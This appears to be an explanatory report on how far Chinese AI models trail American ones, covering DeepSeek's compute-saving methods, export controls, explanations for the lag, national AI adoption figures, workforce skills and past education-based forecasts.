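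Chinese models can gain and lose ground quickly, as they did in autumn 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that it had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on the Artificial Analysis index. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, quoted the firm's expectation that the gap between the best open-weight and closed models would shrink from 12 points to 3. By early December, after further American releases, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap at 11 to 12 points again. On cyberattack skills, AISI found the open-weight lag broadly unchanged since July, when it was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

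The 2026 evidence suggests that Chinese models lag American ones by four to eight months on broad tests, and by somewhat less on everyday coding. The lag is shorter than in 2024, even though the American advantage in compute did not shrink.

### How DeepSeek economized

DeepSeek is the best-documented case of a Chinese laboratory getting more from fewer chips. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, combined several ways of doing so.

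DeepSeek V3's largest compute saving came from a design called mixture of experts. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it divides most of them into groups and activates only a few groups for each token, so it uses 37 billion parameters per token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, and V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10^24. If all 671 billion parameters had been active, the run would have needed 18 times as much compute. The true saving is smaller, because a model that used all its parameters at once would also be more capable.

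DeepSeek also reduced the memory and computation needed for attention, the step in which a model uses information from earlier tokens. For this step, the model stores a record of each token in memory. V3 compresses this record to 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 2,048 in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from the same year. V3.2, in 2025, added sparse attention, which selects a limited number of relevant earlier tokens instead of comparing each new token with all of them. DeepSeek then cut its prices by more than half.

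The third way DeepSeek saved compute was low-precision arithmetic. Laboratories had usually trained models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's calculations with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory and which the chips process about twice as fast. It kept higher precision for the steps where rounding errors would build up. Its engineers also reserved some of each H800's processing units to manage traffic between chips, because the export rules had led to slower links between them.

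V4 Pro took the same ideas further in 2026. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and stores many of them as 4-bit numbers. DeepSeek reported that, with a million tokens of context, the model needs about a quarter of the computation per token that V3.2 does and a tenth of the memory. Training on roughly 32 trillion tokens would have taken about 9 × 10^24 operations by the same rule of thumb, almost three times as many as V3. So DeepSeek kept scaling up, making each step more efficient and using the computation it saved for a larger model.

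DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million for training V3 became famous in early 2025. The figure assumes a rent of $2 an hour for 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800 chips. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that it covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported for its reasoning model R1 covers only the additional training on top of V3. Neither figure is comparable to an American laboratory's annual budget.

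A fairer comparison uses training compute on both sides. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V3.1 took 3.6 × 10^24 operations to train and scores it 138.5 on its capabilities index. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released the same month in 2025, took 4.9 × 10^24 and scored 139.6. The difference in scores is within the margin of error. DeepSeek's engineers achieved about the same efficiency as OpenAI's at that scale, which is impressive, but there is no sign that they were better. OpenAI also had the advantage of being able to learn from its own stronger models.

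These savings also helped DeepSeek serve users. CAISI found that, at the developers' prices, V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

### What Chinese laboratory leaders say about chips

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro, it warned that a shortage of high-end compute limited how many users it could serve, and said it expected to cut the price once Huawei's new systems arrived in quantity.

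At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years at 20% or less (eWeek, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026). He said American laboratories could devote a great deal of compute to next-generation research, while his own side used most of its chips to meet customer demand. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said at the same conference that the gap might be widening.

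The people making these claims have an interest in them, since a founder who blames a lack of chips is excusing a second-place model and perhaps lobbying for imports. But they were also criticizing their own products, which companies seldom do, and Lin's account matches the theory. A laboratory does research with the compute left over after serving its users, so a company with few chips has to cut experiments first.

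Running models on Chinese chips is also easier than training on them. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model and that DeepSeek still served most of its output from Western hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the difficulty to buggy, poorly documented software. The situation may be improving. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible, alongside leaked remarks by Liang.

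### Four explanations for a short lag

Analysts explain the short lag in four main ways, and each implies something different about its future.

| Explanation | If American laboratories block distillation | If China receives millions of H200s | If the controls stay tight to 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent made up for chips | Little change | Lag shrinks | Lag keeps shrinking |
| Distillation and open research did the work | Lag grows | Little change | Lag stays at a few months |
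| Controls take years to bite | Little change | Lag stays short | Lag grows as stockpiles run out |
| Compute already limits China | Little change | Lag shrinks | Lag persists or grows |

The timing supports the talent explanation, because the lag shortened as more Chinese-trained researchers stayed in China. DeepSeek's team was also largely homegrown. According to 佘, Moonshot likewise credits Kimi K3's progress to its own architecture, including a new optimizer and a form of attention that needs less compute. The comparison with gpt-oss-120b weakens the explanation, because equal skill cannot account for a lag of only a few months. A country with equally good methods and a seventh of the compute should be about 13 months behind.

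The most obvious explanation for China's shortened lag is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. MiniMax allegedly collected over 13 million, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek about 150,000. If an exchange averages 5,000 tokens, Moonshot's share comes to 17 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text used to train DeepSeek's V3. Such data can still be valuable in the later stages of training, when a small number of good examples can improve a model considerably. But MiniMax, which was accused of taking the most, did not build the best Chinese model, so distillation alone does not explain which laboratories succeeded.

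In the months after July 2026, American companies tightened their defenses, three US security agencies issued a warning about distillation, and Chinese developers released no flagship model for about two months. 佘 reports that many observers took this gap as proof that Chinese progress had depended on copying, and argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro refuted them. Neither inference is safe, because a three-month gap between flagship models is normal, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so Moonshot might have collected useful data before the defenses went up.

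Kimi K3's abilities are uneven. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it could not take full control of a target in any of 41 software-hacking tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. This is plausible, because American developers block many hacking requests, which leaves little to copy. Moonshot may instead have concentrated on coding for paying customers, which would also explain the gap. K3.1 Pro's much stronger results on AISI's exercises three months later are some evidence against the idea that Chinese laboratories need distillation to build these skills.

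Open research leaves less evidence than distillation but has probably mattered at least as much. Google researchers published the transformer and the modern form of mixture of experts years before DeepSeek used them. DeepSeek published its own improvements, which its Chinese competitors then adopted.

The view that controls take years to have an effect is the hardest to refute, because its prediction is mostly about the future. The evidence on supply supports it. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips it could legally buy before October 2023, a third of Huawei's 2026 output depends on foreign memory that is about to run out, and each new American data center widens the gap in compute. If this view is right, China's lag in AI capability should begin to grow around 2027 or 2028, unless H200 imports arrive first. However, someone who held this view in 2023 might have expected the lag to grow by 2025,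 and it did not.

The last explanation is that compute already limits China, and that there would be no lag without the controls. Lin and Liang both describe such a limit, and no Chinese model led the Epoch Capabilities Index from 2023 through 2025. But there would be a lag under the other explanations too, so it is weak evidence for this one. H200 imports would be a better test. If Chinese companies receive many H200s and the lag has not narrowed about a year later, a chip shortage was probably not what kept them behind.

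## Workforce skills and the use of AI across an economy

Few businesses need the newest model, so a country whose models trail by six months could compensate by using AI in more of its hospitals, factories and offices. The skills of the whole workforce should matter most for this wider use.

### Ding's theory of technological leadership

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the country that spreads a major technology most widely across its economy gains the most from it, even if another country invented it. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which have uses in almost every industry. They raise productivity only after those industries reorganize around them, which takes decades, so an inventor's head start of a few years matters little.

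Ding argues that the scarce resource is a broad supply of ordinary engineers. Every factory, railway and bank needs someone to adapt the technology to its own work, and no country has enough brilliant scientists to do that. He therefore looks at how widely colleges teach the relevant kind of engineering and whether engineers share standards that let one firm's solution work in another.

Between about 1870 and 1914, the United States overtook Britain as the most productive large economy. Germany had a better claim to lead in science, and its chemical companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes. Ding thinks machine tools mattered more than chemicals, because they cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts, and American manufacturers used them to make many products, including sewing machines and bicycles. American colleges and technical institutes trained mechanical engineers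 in large numbers, and the profession agreed on common sizes for screws and other parts. Britain relied more on apprenticeship.

In the 1980s, many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States because Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and memory chips. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because its universities had set up many computer science departments early on. Their graduates took computers into banks, shops and offices, while Japan trained fewer software engineers and computerized more slowly.

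Both cases have other explanations. The United States had a huge domestic market and cheap raw materials in 1900, and Japan's property and stock markets crashed in the early 1990s. American companies also invented much of modern computing, so the Japanese case does not separate the benefits of spreading a technology from those of inventing it.

Ding applied the theory to China in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023). Using indicators from a 2020 global index, he found that China ranked about 14th on average for its capacity to innovate but about 47th for its capacity to spread innovations. He has also counted 159 universities in the United States and 29 in China with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. On this view, China's many elite researchers matter less than the number of places that teach competent AI engineering. Both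 sets of figures are several years old, and Chinese universities have expanded quickly since.

The main objection to applying Ding's theory to AI is that AI can do some of the adapting itself. A language model takes instructions in plain words and writes the software that connects it to a company's records, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. A country short of engineers may therefore be able to rent AI that does engineering work. AI also speeds up AI research, so a lead in invention could grow within a few years instead of fading over decades.

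Besides software engineers, using AI requires people who know which steps in a hospital or a garment factory are worth changing. Kerry and Mishra modeled how countries' AI specialties relate to the goods and services they already produce, and found that countries rarely move into unrelated fields. This suggests that AI still depends on what the local workforce knows, even if it needs fewer engineers.

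### Which countries use AI most

Microsoft publishes the broadest comparison, estimating the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. The global share was 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore at 64.3% (Thai news site RYT9, 2026). The United States was 21st, at 33.0%.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that AI use in the previous quarter was just under 50% in Norway, Ireland and France, and 16.4% in China, which ranked below India. Of the ten countries with the highest use, only France has a company that trains large general-purpose models from scratch and competes near the frontier, unless Google DeepMind is counted as British. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* accordingly describes deployment as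 "fairly independent of development".

Anthropic's Economic Index measures use of the company's Claude models. Anthropic found that Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea had the highest use relative to their working-age populations. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from its working-age population, and India 0.27 times as much. Anthropic also found that a country with 1% higher income per person had 0.7% higher use. At that rate, a country twice as rich as another would use Claude about 60% more.

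Income explains the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries better than it explains the differences among rich ones. Americans earn more on average than the French, the Spanish or New Zealanders, but a smaller share of them use AI in Microsoft's data.

Internet access also affects AI use. In Microsoft's first-quarter figures, 27.5% of people in the richer countries of the Global North used AI, against 15.4% in the Global South, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. Internet access was 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South. Among people online, roughly 31% in the North and 23% in the South used AI, a ratio of 1.3 to 1. But Microsoft uses internet access to calculate its estimates of AI use, so part of the relationship between the two comes from its method.

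South Korea shows how fast AI use can change while skills stay the same. The share of people using AI there rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) credits government policy, a craze for AI-generated pictures, and large improvements in models' Korean. On a benchmark based on the national university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16 and GPT-5 scored 100. If better Korean was a large part of the reason, American laboratories contributed more to the rise in use than Korean schools did.

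### What the figures miss

Microsoft estimates AI use from records that its own software collects, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), the measure covers only selected websites and apps, so it leaves out AI built into other software. Coverage is also poor in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Some countries receive a regional average, and twelve West African countries, including Nigeria and Guinea-Bissau, all have the same estimate, 10.1%.

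China's position is the most doubtful. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek had 89% of the Chinese market in 2025, but the Chinese data company QuestMobile found that ByteDance's Doubao had overtaken it by August. Microsoft's measure therefore probably misses large Chinese apps. The state-run China Internet Network Information Center counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8% of the whole population, while Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of working-age people used it.

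Surveys also give much higher figures for the United States. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, about twice Microsoft's figure. The Chinese share would be about 62% if all 602 million Chinese users were of working age. Some are not, so the two countries may be roughly level. The Claude data cannot be used for this comparison because Anthropic does not offer its models in China.

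These counts don't distinguish someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe from a company that has rebuilt its accounting around AI. Business surveys give a better picture of how heavily firms use it. CFR reports a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, in which 27% did not use AI, 33% used it infrequently, 31% moderately and 7% significantly. The barrier firms named most often was a lack of AI skills. That supports the case for human capital, though managers may find it easier to blame their staff's skills than their own decisions.

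Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The US Census Bureau's figure was about 17% at the end of that year, but it includes smaller firms, which use AI less. The American figure rose from about 10% when the bureau reworded its question to cover AI in any business function instead of only in producing goods or services, so small differences between countries may reflect survey wording rather than actual AI use.

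### Adult skills and AI use

PISA tests teenagers, most of whom have not started work, so the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) is a better measure of today's workforce. In 2023 it tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies, on a scale from 0 to 500. The average numeracy score was 263. The United States scored 249, and 34% of its adults were at or below Level 1, the lowest numbered level, compared with 25% across the OECD. China, India and the UAE did not take part.

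| Country | Adult numeracy, 2023 | People using AI, early 2026 | Businesses using AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 294 | 29.5% | 37.8% |
| Japan | 291 | 22.5% | – |
| Sweden | 285 | 36.1% | 35.0% |
| Norway | 285 | 48.6% | – |
| Denmark | 279 | 31.2% | 42.0% |
| Singapore | 274 | 63.4% | – |
| France | 257 | 47.8% | – |
| South Korea | 253 | 37.1% | – |
| United States | 249 | 31.3% | – |
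| Poland | 239 | 31.0% | 8.4% |

The second column of percentages comes from Eurostat and covers only selected EU members. The table omits the American business figure because the Census Bureau counts firms differently.

Adult numeracy is a weak guide to how many people use AI. Across the 29 countries in both PIAAC and Microsoft's first-quarter data, the rank correlation between numeracy and AI use is 0.24. This comparison uses England's numeracy scores for Britain and Flanders's for Belgium. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in five. The correlation is weak mostly because of Finland and Japan, the two countries with the highest numeracy scores. It rises to 0.47 without them, but that figure is unreliable because they were dropped for not fitting the pattern.

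Business use of AI matches adult skills much better, at least at the extremes. Denmark, Finland and Sweden had the EU's three highest shares of businesses using AI, and all three are among the eight most numerate countries in PIAAC. Poland had one of the lowest shares and the third-lowest numeracy score. In Microsoft's data, Poland and Denmark are almost level. Fitting AI into a company's work seems to take more skill than trying a chatbot. The Nordic countries are also rich and had digital government and good broadband long before AI, so these figures cannot show how much of their lead comes from skills.

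Japan is the clearest exception. It came second in numeracy but 48th in the world in AI use in early 2026, though use rose to 24.7% in the following quarter. An online survey by Japan's communications ministry, published in 2025, found that 26.7% of Japanese respondents had tried generative AI, compared with 68.8% of Americans and 81.2% of Chinese. Online panels overstate use, but they should do so in Japan too.

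Ding's theory offers an explanation, because it concerns engineers who know a particular technology rather than general ability. In 2015, about 72% of Japan's information technology workers worked for technology companies, compared with about 35% in the United States, according to Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency. A typical Japanese manufacturer or bank therefore had fewer employees who could adapt new software. Anthropic (2026) similarly found that US states with more computer and mathematical workers used Claude more. But the states were converging so fast that use per person could be equal within two to five years, much sooner than Ding's historical cases would suggest.

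### Does AI help weaker or stronger workers more?

Some experiments have found that AI helps less skilled workers most, and others that it helps skilled workers most. If the first pattern holds, a country with a weak school system gains more from AI and needs human capital less. If the second holds, AI widens the existing differences between countries.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). The company gave agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents received it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. With it, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less experienced and less skilled agents resolved about 30% more. The best agents gained almost nothing, and the quality of their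 work fell slightly.

Most of the agents worked outside the United States, many in the Philippines, so the result applies directly to countries that sell customer support. The AI assistant was trained on past conversations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues think it passed on the habits of the best agents. Skilled people were still necessary, but a few could supply the know-how for thousands of others in any country.

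In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, based on GPT-4, that they could message on WhatsApp. On average, the adviser had no effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the experiment did about 15% better with the adviser, and those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

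The most likely reason for the difference is the kind of work. A support agent receives a suggested answer to a narrow question, whereas a business owner must decide what to ask and which advice to follow. As AI takes over more routine answering, a larger share of the remaining work will resemble the Kenyan owners', which would make broad skills more valuable to a country. Both studies used models much less capable than today's, and a better one might have helped the weaker owners avoid some mistakes.

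Using AI can also affect how people acquire skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, with or without an AI assistant. The group with AI was not significantly faster and scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the group without it. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who let it write the code. The sample was small and the quiz came right after the task, but if a country relies on AI to make up for weak training, its workers could learn less on the job.

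### The compute that everyday use requires

The chips that serve a country's AI users can be almost anywhere, because a text answer contains little data and a data center abroad can return it in seconds.

Ordinary chatbot use needs only modest amounts of compute. OpenAI reported about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that the company had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if every chip had served users, that would be one chip for about 400 people. Finland has about a million working-age AI users by Microsoft's figures, so it would need at most about 2,400 H100s for chatbot use. Renting them at $2.50 an hour would cost about $53 million a year, or 0.02% of national income.

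AI agents that work for hours at a time need much more compute. By the same calculation, a chatbot user costs at most about $53 a year, while one attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 at one of TasteVal's research tasks cost $282. If each of Finland's million users gave an agent one such task a week, the total would be about $15 billion a year, or 5% of national income. This is an extreme example, because most office tasks are much shorter and the price of a given capability falls quickly. But it shows why compute could come to limit use as well as research, and poorer countries would reach that limit first.

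Renting also depends on the supplier's willingness to sell. When Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models worldwide in June 2026, foreign workforces lost access regardless of their skills.

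## Stereotypes about national education systems as forecasts

Politicians, investors and journalists often base their forecasts of the AI competition on beliefs about how countries teach their children. One common belief is that East Asian schools drill facts and stifle invention. Another is that America will lose because its schools are failing. A few writers go further and argue that some nations are more intelligent than others.

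### Who holds these beliefs

In 2015 Carly Fiorina, a former head of Hewlett-Packard and then a candidate for US president, bluntly expressed the belief about East Asia. She argued that American schools should not copy China's because "the Chinese can take a test, but what they can't do is innovate" (Fortune, 2015). ChinaFile's *Chinese Netizens to Fiorina* reported that the remark drew a good deal of support in China.

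According to a review in the South China Morning Post, *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Dragon?* by Yong Zhao, an education professor who grew up in China, argues that memorization and hard work can produce excellent test scores without producing creative people, and that fierce competition smothers curiosity and encourages cheating. In an essay adapted from the book, Zhao (2014) adds that Chinese people are by nature no less creative than anyone else, and he blames institutions, which a government could change.

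Such views were also common among people who knew Chinese technology well. Around 2010, Kai-Fu Lee, who had run Google's business in China, said that no Chinese Apple or Google was likely to appear for 50 or 100 years. Segal, in *Won't be an Apple or Google in China*, concluded that Lee was mainly criticizing the school system, which Lee thought gave entrepreneurs too little practice in thinking without restrictions. Atkinson (2024), in *The World's Innovation Fire-Breathing Dragon*, rejects this view but says it prevails among scholars of the Chinese economy, who also point to a risk-averse culture, weak patent protection and state interference.

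The best-known statement about failing American schools is *A Nation at Risk*, which a government commission published in 1983. The idea returned in 2025, when Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, credited China's AI successes to fierce competition in its schools. He warned that the United States risked losing its technological lead unless it reformed its own schools, according to a New York Times article that DT Next reprinted as *What DeepSeek's success says about China's ability to nurture talent*. The belief has a plausible basis, since Hanushek and Woessmann found that countries with better test scores had faster economic growth.

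Some academics also defend the claim about intelligence. In *The Intelligence of Nations*, Henss calls average cognitive performance the most important determinant of a nation's development and estimates an IQ for each of 205 countries.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

| Date | Belief | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957, after Sputnik | Soviet schools teach more science than American ones | The Soviet Union will lead in technology | The United States was first to land people on the Moon and led in computing |
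| 1983, *A Nation at Risk* | American schools are mediocre | Foreign competitors, especially Japan, will overtake America | Japan's economy fell far behind after 1995 |
| 1982–83, Fifth Generation project | Japan's planners and engineers can jump ahead in AI | Japan will dominate advanced computing | The project ended in 1992 with little commercial effect |
| About 2010, Kai-Fu Lee | Chinese schools discourage independent thinking | No Chinese Apple or Google for 50 to 100 years | ByteDance, founded in 2012, built TikTok |
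| 2014, *Why China Can't Innovate* | Party control limits universities and companies | China will probably adapt technology, not lead | Mixed |
| Before 2025, DeepSeek | Chinese companies mostly copy | No Chinese laboratory will come close to the frontier soon | Chinese models trail by months |

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957 largely because it had built a very big missile to carry heavy nuclear warheads, but many Americans blamed their schools. Life magazine contrasted a hard-working Moscow pupil with a carefree one in Chicago. The implied forecast, that better schools would keep the Soviet Union ahead, is hard to judge because Americans acted on it. In 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and science teaching, and American universities awarded about three times as many doctorates in 1970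 as in 1960.

That excuse does not work for *A Nation at Risk*. In April, Education Week (1983) reported the commission's warning of "a rising tide of mediocrity" and of competitors overtaking the country. In July, Education Week (1983) treated a new Nissan truck factory in Tennessee, which employed 2,200 Americans, as a sign that America was losing its edge, and reported that experts put much of the blame on mathematics and science teaching. At market exchange rates, Japan's economy was about 70% of the size of America's in 1995 and about 14% in 2024. The weak yen exaggerates the fall, but Japan clearly did not overtake the United States. Better schools were not the reason, since American 17-year-olds scored about the same on national tests in 2012 as in the early 1970s.

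Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Over ten years it spent roughly $400 million on computers that would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans that Japan might take the lead in AI. The project's engineers built working machines, but ordinary processors improved so quickly that few customers needed special ones, and the major advances in AI later came from learning from data instead of from rules written by experts. Japan's schools were as good in 1992 as in 1982, but the planners had chosen the wrong technique, and schoolchildren's test scores could not have revealed that.

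People cited exam-driven schooling as a reason to fear Japan in the 1980s and as a reason not to fear China in the 2010s, so it supports neither prediction. Atkinson points out that people had earlier made the same assumption about South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore as they later did about China. Today Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's leading processors, and South Korean companies make most of the memory used alongside them.

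In *Why China Can't Innovate* (Harvard Business Review, 2014), Regina Abrami, William Kirby and Warren McFarlan see some merit in the stereotype of "rule-bound rote learners". But they conclude that the obstacle to innovation is politics, not the ability of the Chinese people, which they call boundless. They cite the Communist Party representative required in any company with more than 50 employees and the party secretaries who outrank university presidents. They also thought that Chinese companies earned so much from small improvements that they had little reason to attempt breakthroughs.

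Several of Abrami, Kirby and McFarlan's predictions came true. They expected China to award more doctorates than any other country and its universities to be among the world's leaders in science and engineering. Peking and Tsinghua universities now have more authors at NeurIPS than any other institution. They also doubted that China could go from adapting technology to leading it, and on AI the evidence is still ambiguous. Chinese models trail American ones by some months, which is what we would expect if China were skilled at adapting technology but not leading, but a shortage of chips would have the same effect. Outside AI, their doubts look weaker. China ranked 14th in the Global Innovation Index when the Lowy Institute compared its ranking with their 2014 warning, and tenth by 2025.

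Lee's forecast covers several more decades, but he has already abandoned it. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), he argued that Chinese companies could match or beat American ones at turning AI into products.

After DeepSeek, commentators reversed the stereotype. World Economic Forum (2025) published an argument that people should not have been surprised, because the scale of China's science education was visible to anyone, as were its computing infrastructure, applied research and coordinated government policy. Chinese bloggers praised their country's schools. *DeepSeek's Chinese-Style Innovation Restores China's Educational Confidence*, an article in a Chinese education journal, credits the country's basic education with teaching students to solve complex problems.

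Explaining DeepSeek by China's large number of science graduates is hindsight. India also trains enormous numbers of them but has no laboratory close to the frontier, so an analyst who had predicted DeepSeek from graduate numbers alone would have predicted an Indian equivalent as well.

### Do exam-driven schools produce less creative students?

In 2022, PISA tested creative thinking for the first time, in 64 countries and economies. Students had to produce original and varied ideas, such as for a story or a campaign to raise awareness of a problem (OECD, 2024). The scale runs from 0 to 60. The scores below come from a list published by Singapore's Ministry of Education, with mathematics scores from the same year for comparison.

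| Country or economy | Creative thinking | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 41 | 575 |
| South Korea | 38 | 527 |
| Canada | 38 | 497 |
| Australia | 37 | 487 |
| Finland | 36 | 484 |
| OECD average | 33 | 472 |
| Taiwan | 33 | 547 |
| France | 32 | 474 |
| Macao | 32 | 552 |
| Hong Kong | 32 | 540 |

Singapore and South Korea have some of the most competitive school systems in the world, and they came first and second on the PISA 2022 creative thinking test. According to the OECD, their students also scored about three points or more above what their other results would predict. This is strong evidence against the claim that exam pressure by itself destroys creativity.

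The results from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan give the stereotype some support. Their students were far above average in mathematics but no better than average in creative thinking. However, Hong Kong and Macao were only one point below the OECD average in creative thinking, level with France and Israel, and the best and worst countries were 28 points apart. France and Israel have more notable AI models than South Korea, so creative thinking scores are no better than mathematics scores at predicting which countries build AI.

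The test cannot settle the question for the United States and China, the two main competitors in AI. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Global performance of creative thinking in PISA 2022* (2024) lists Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan but not Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu or Zhejiang, which took no part in PISA that year because the pandemic had closed their schools. Japan and the United States did not take the creative thinking test either. Using the results as evidence about mainland Chinese students means extrapolating from places with separate school systems.

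School tests may also miss many creative people. The OECD's *Creative thinking* reports that about half of the students who excelled in creative thinking did not excel in mathematics, reading or science. But inventing a story is very different from inventing a training algorithm, and nobody has shown that the creative thinking test predicts scientific work.

### What students learn at university

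Prashant Loyalka, an education researcher at Stanford University, and colleagues studied students much closer to the AI workforce. They gave a two-hour computer science exam to final-year students in China (678), India (364) and Russia (551), and compared them with 6,847 American seniors, according to Stanford News' *Computer science college seniors in U.S. outperform peers in China* (2019). The exam covered programming, algorithms and software engineering.

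American computer science seniors scored 0.76 to 0.88 standard deviations higher than seniors in China, India and Russia, according to *Computer Science Skills Across China, India, Russia, and the United States* (Loyalka and colleagues, 2019). If scores follow a bell curve, the average American senior did better than 78% to 81% of seniors in those countries. Seniors at elite American institutions had a similar lead over seniors at elite institutions in the other countries, and seniors at elite Chinese universities scored about as well as ordinary American seniors. The gap remained when the researchers counted only the 89% of Americans in the sample whose best language was English alone, so foreign students did not cause it.

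The result doesn't fit the expectation that America will lose because of its schools. American teenagers are average at mathematics, but those who complete a computer science degree are well ahead of their Chinese counterparts. Part of the gap may not come from teaching. Perry notes in *U.S. Students Have Achieved World Domination in Computer Science Skills* that the researchers translated an American exam for China and Russia. Also, more than a third of American students who begin a bachelor's degree don't finish it within six years, so American seniors are a more selected group than seniors in a country where nearly everyone graduates.

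A later study, *STEM Student Learning across Countries* (Loyalka, Liu and Chirikov, 2021), examined what more than 30,000 computer science and electrical engineering students in China, India and Russia gained at university. It used American data on critical thinking for comparison. The critical thinking test measured whether students could build valid arguments, weigh evidence and tell causes from explanations.

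Chinese students began university with about the same critical thinking skills as Americans and much stronger skills than Indians and Russians. This is the most direct evidence against the stereotype, because they had just come through the exam system that supposedly prevents independent thought. Their critical thinking did not improve in the first two years of university and declined in the last two, while Americans' improved markedly, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *University Education in China*. Chinese students also made no progress in mathematics and physics in the first two years, while Indians improved in both and Russians in mathematics. Elite universities in China, India and Russia admitted better students but did not teach them more.

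In Times Higher Education's *Many science courses 'fail to improve critical thinking'*, Loyalka attributes the weakness to Chinese students being virtually guaranteed to pass their courses. If he is right, the cause is too little pressure at university, almost the reverse of the usual complaint about Chinese schools.

China has overtaken the United States as the largest employer of elite researchers since the two studies appeared, although a forecaster who read them at the time might have expected it to fall behind in AI. The studies were not wrong, but they measured typical students. The top 1% of the Chinese sample in the 2019 study was about seven people, and even the elite category covers far more universities than Tsinghua and Peking, where many of DeepSeek's employees studied.

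### National IQ rankings

Most rankings of national intelligence go back to the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, who published their first database in 2002. They collected published IQ test results for groups of people in different countries, adjusted them to a scale on which Britain scores 100, and averaged them for each country. They had results for only 81 of their 185 countries and estimated the rest from neighboring or similar countries.

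Many of the studies are weak evidence about a whole nation. The figure for Somalia came from one study of children in a refugee camp, according to BBC Science Focus' *'It's rigged'*. Rebecca Sear, a psychologist at Brunel University of London, says some samples had too many children or rural people and the errors were systematically biased. In 2010, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues tried to reproduce the low estimates for Africa and could not, partly because Lynn had chosen studies without a clear rule. Wicherts thinks a newer version by David Becker still has many of the same flaws, according to Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of 'fundamentally flawed' database*.

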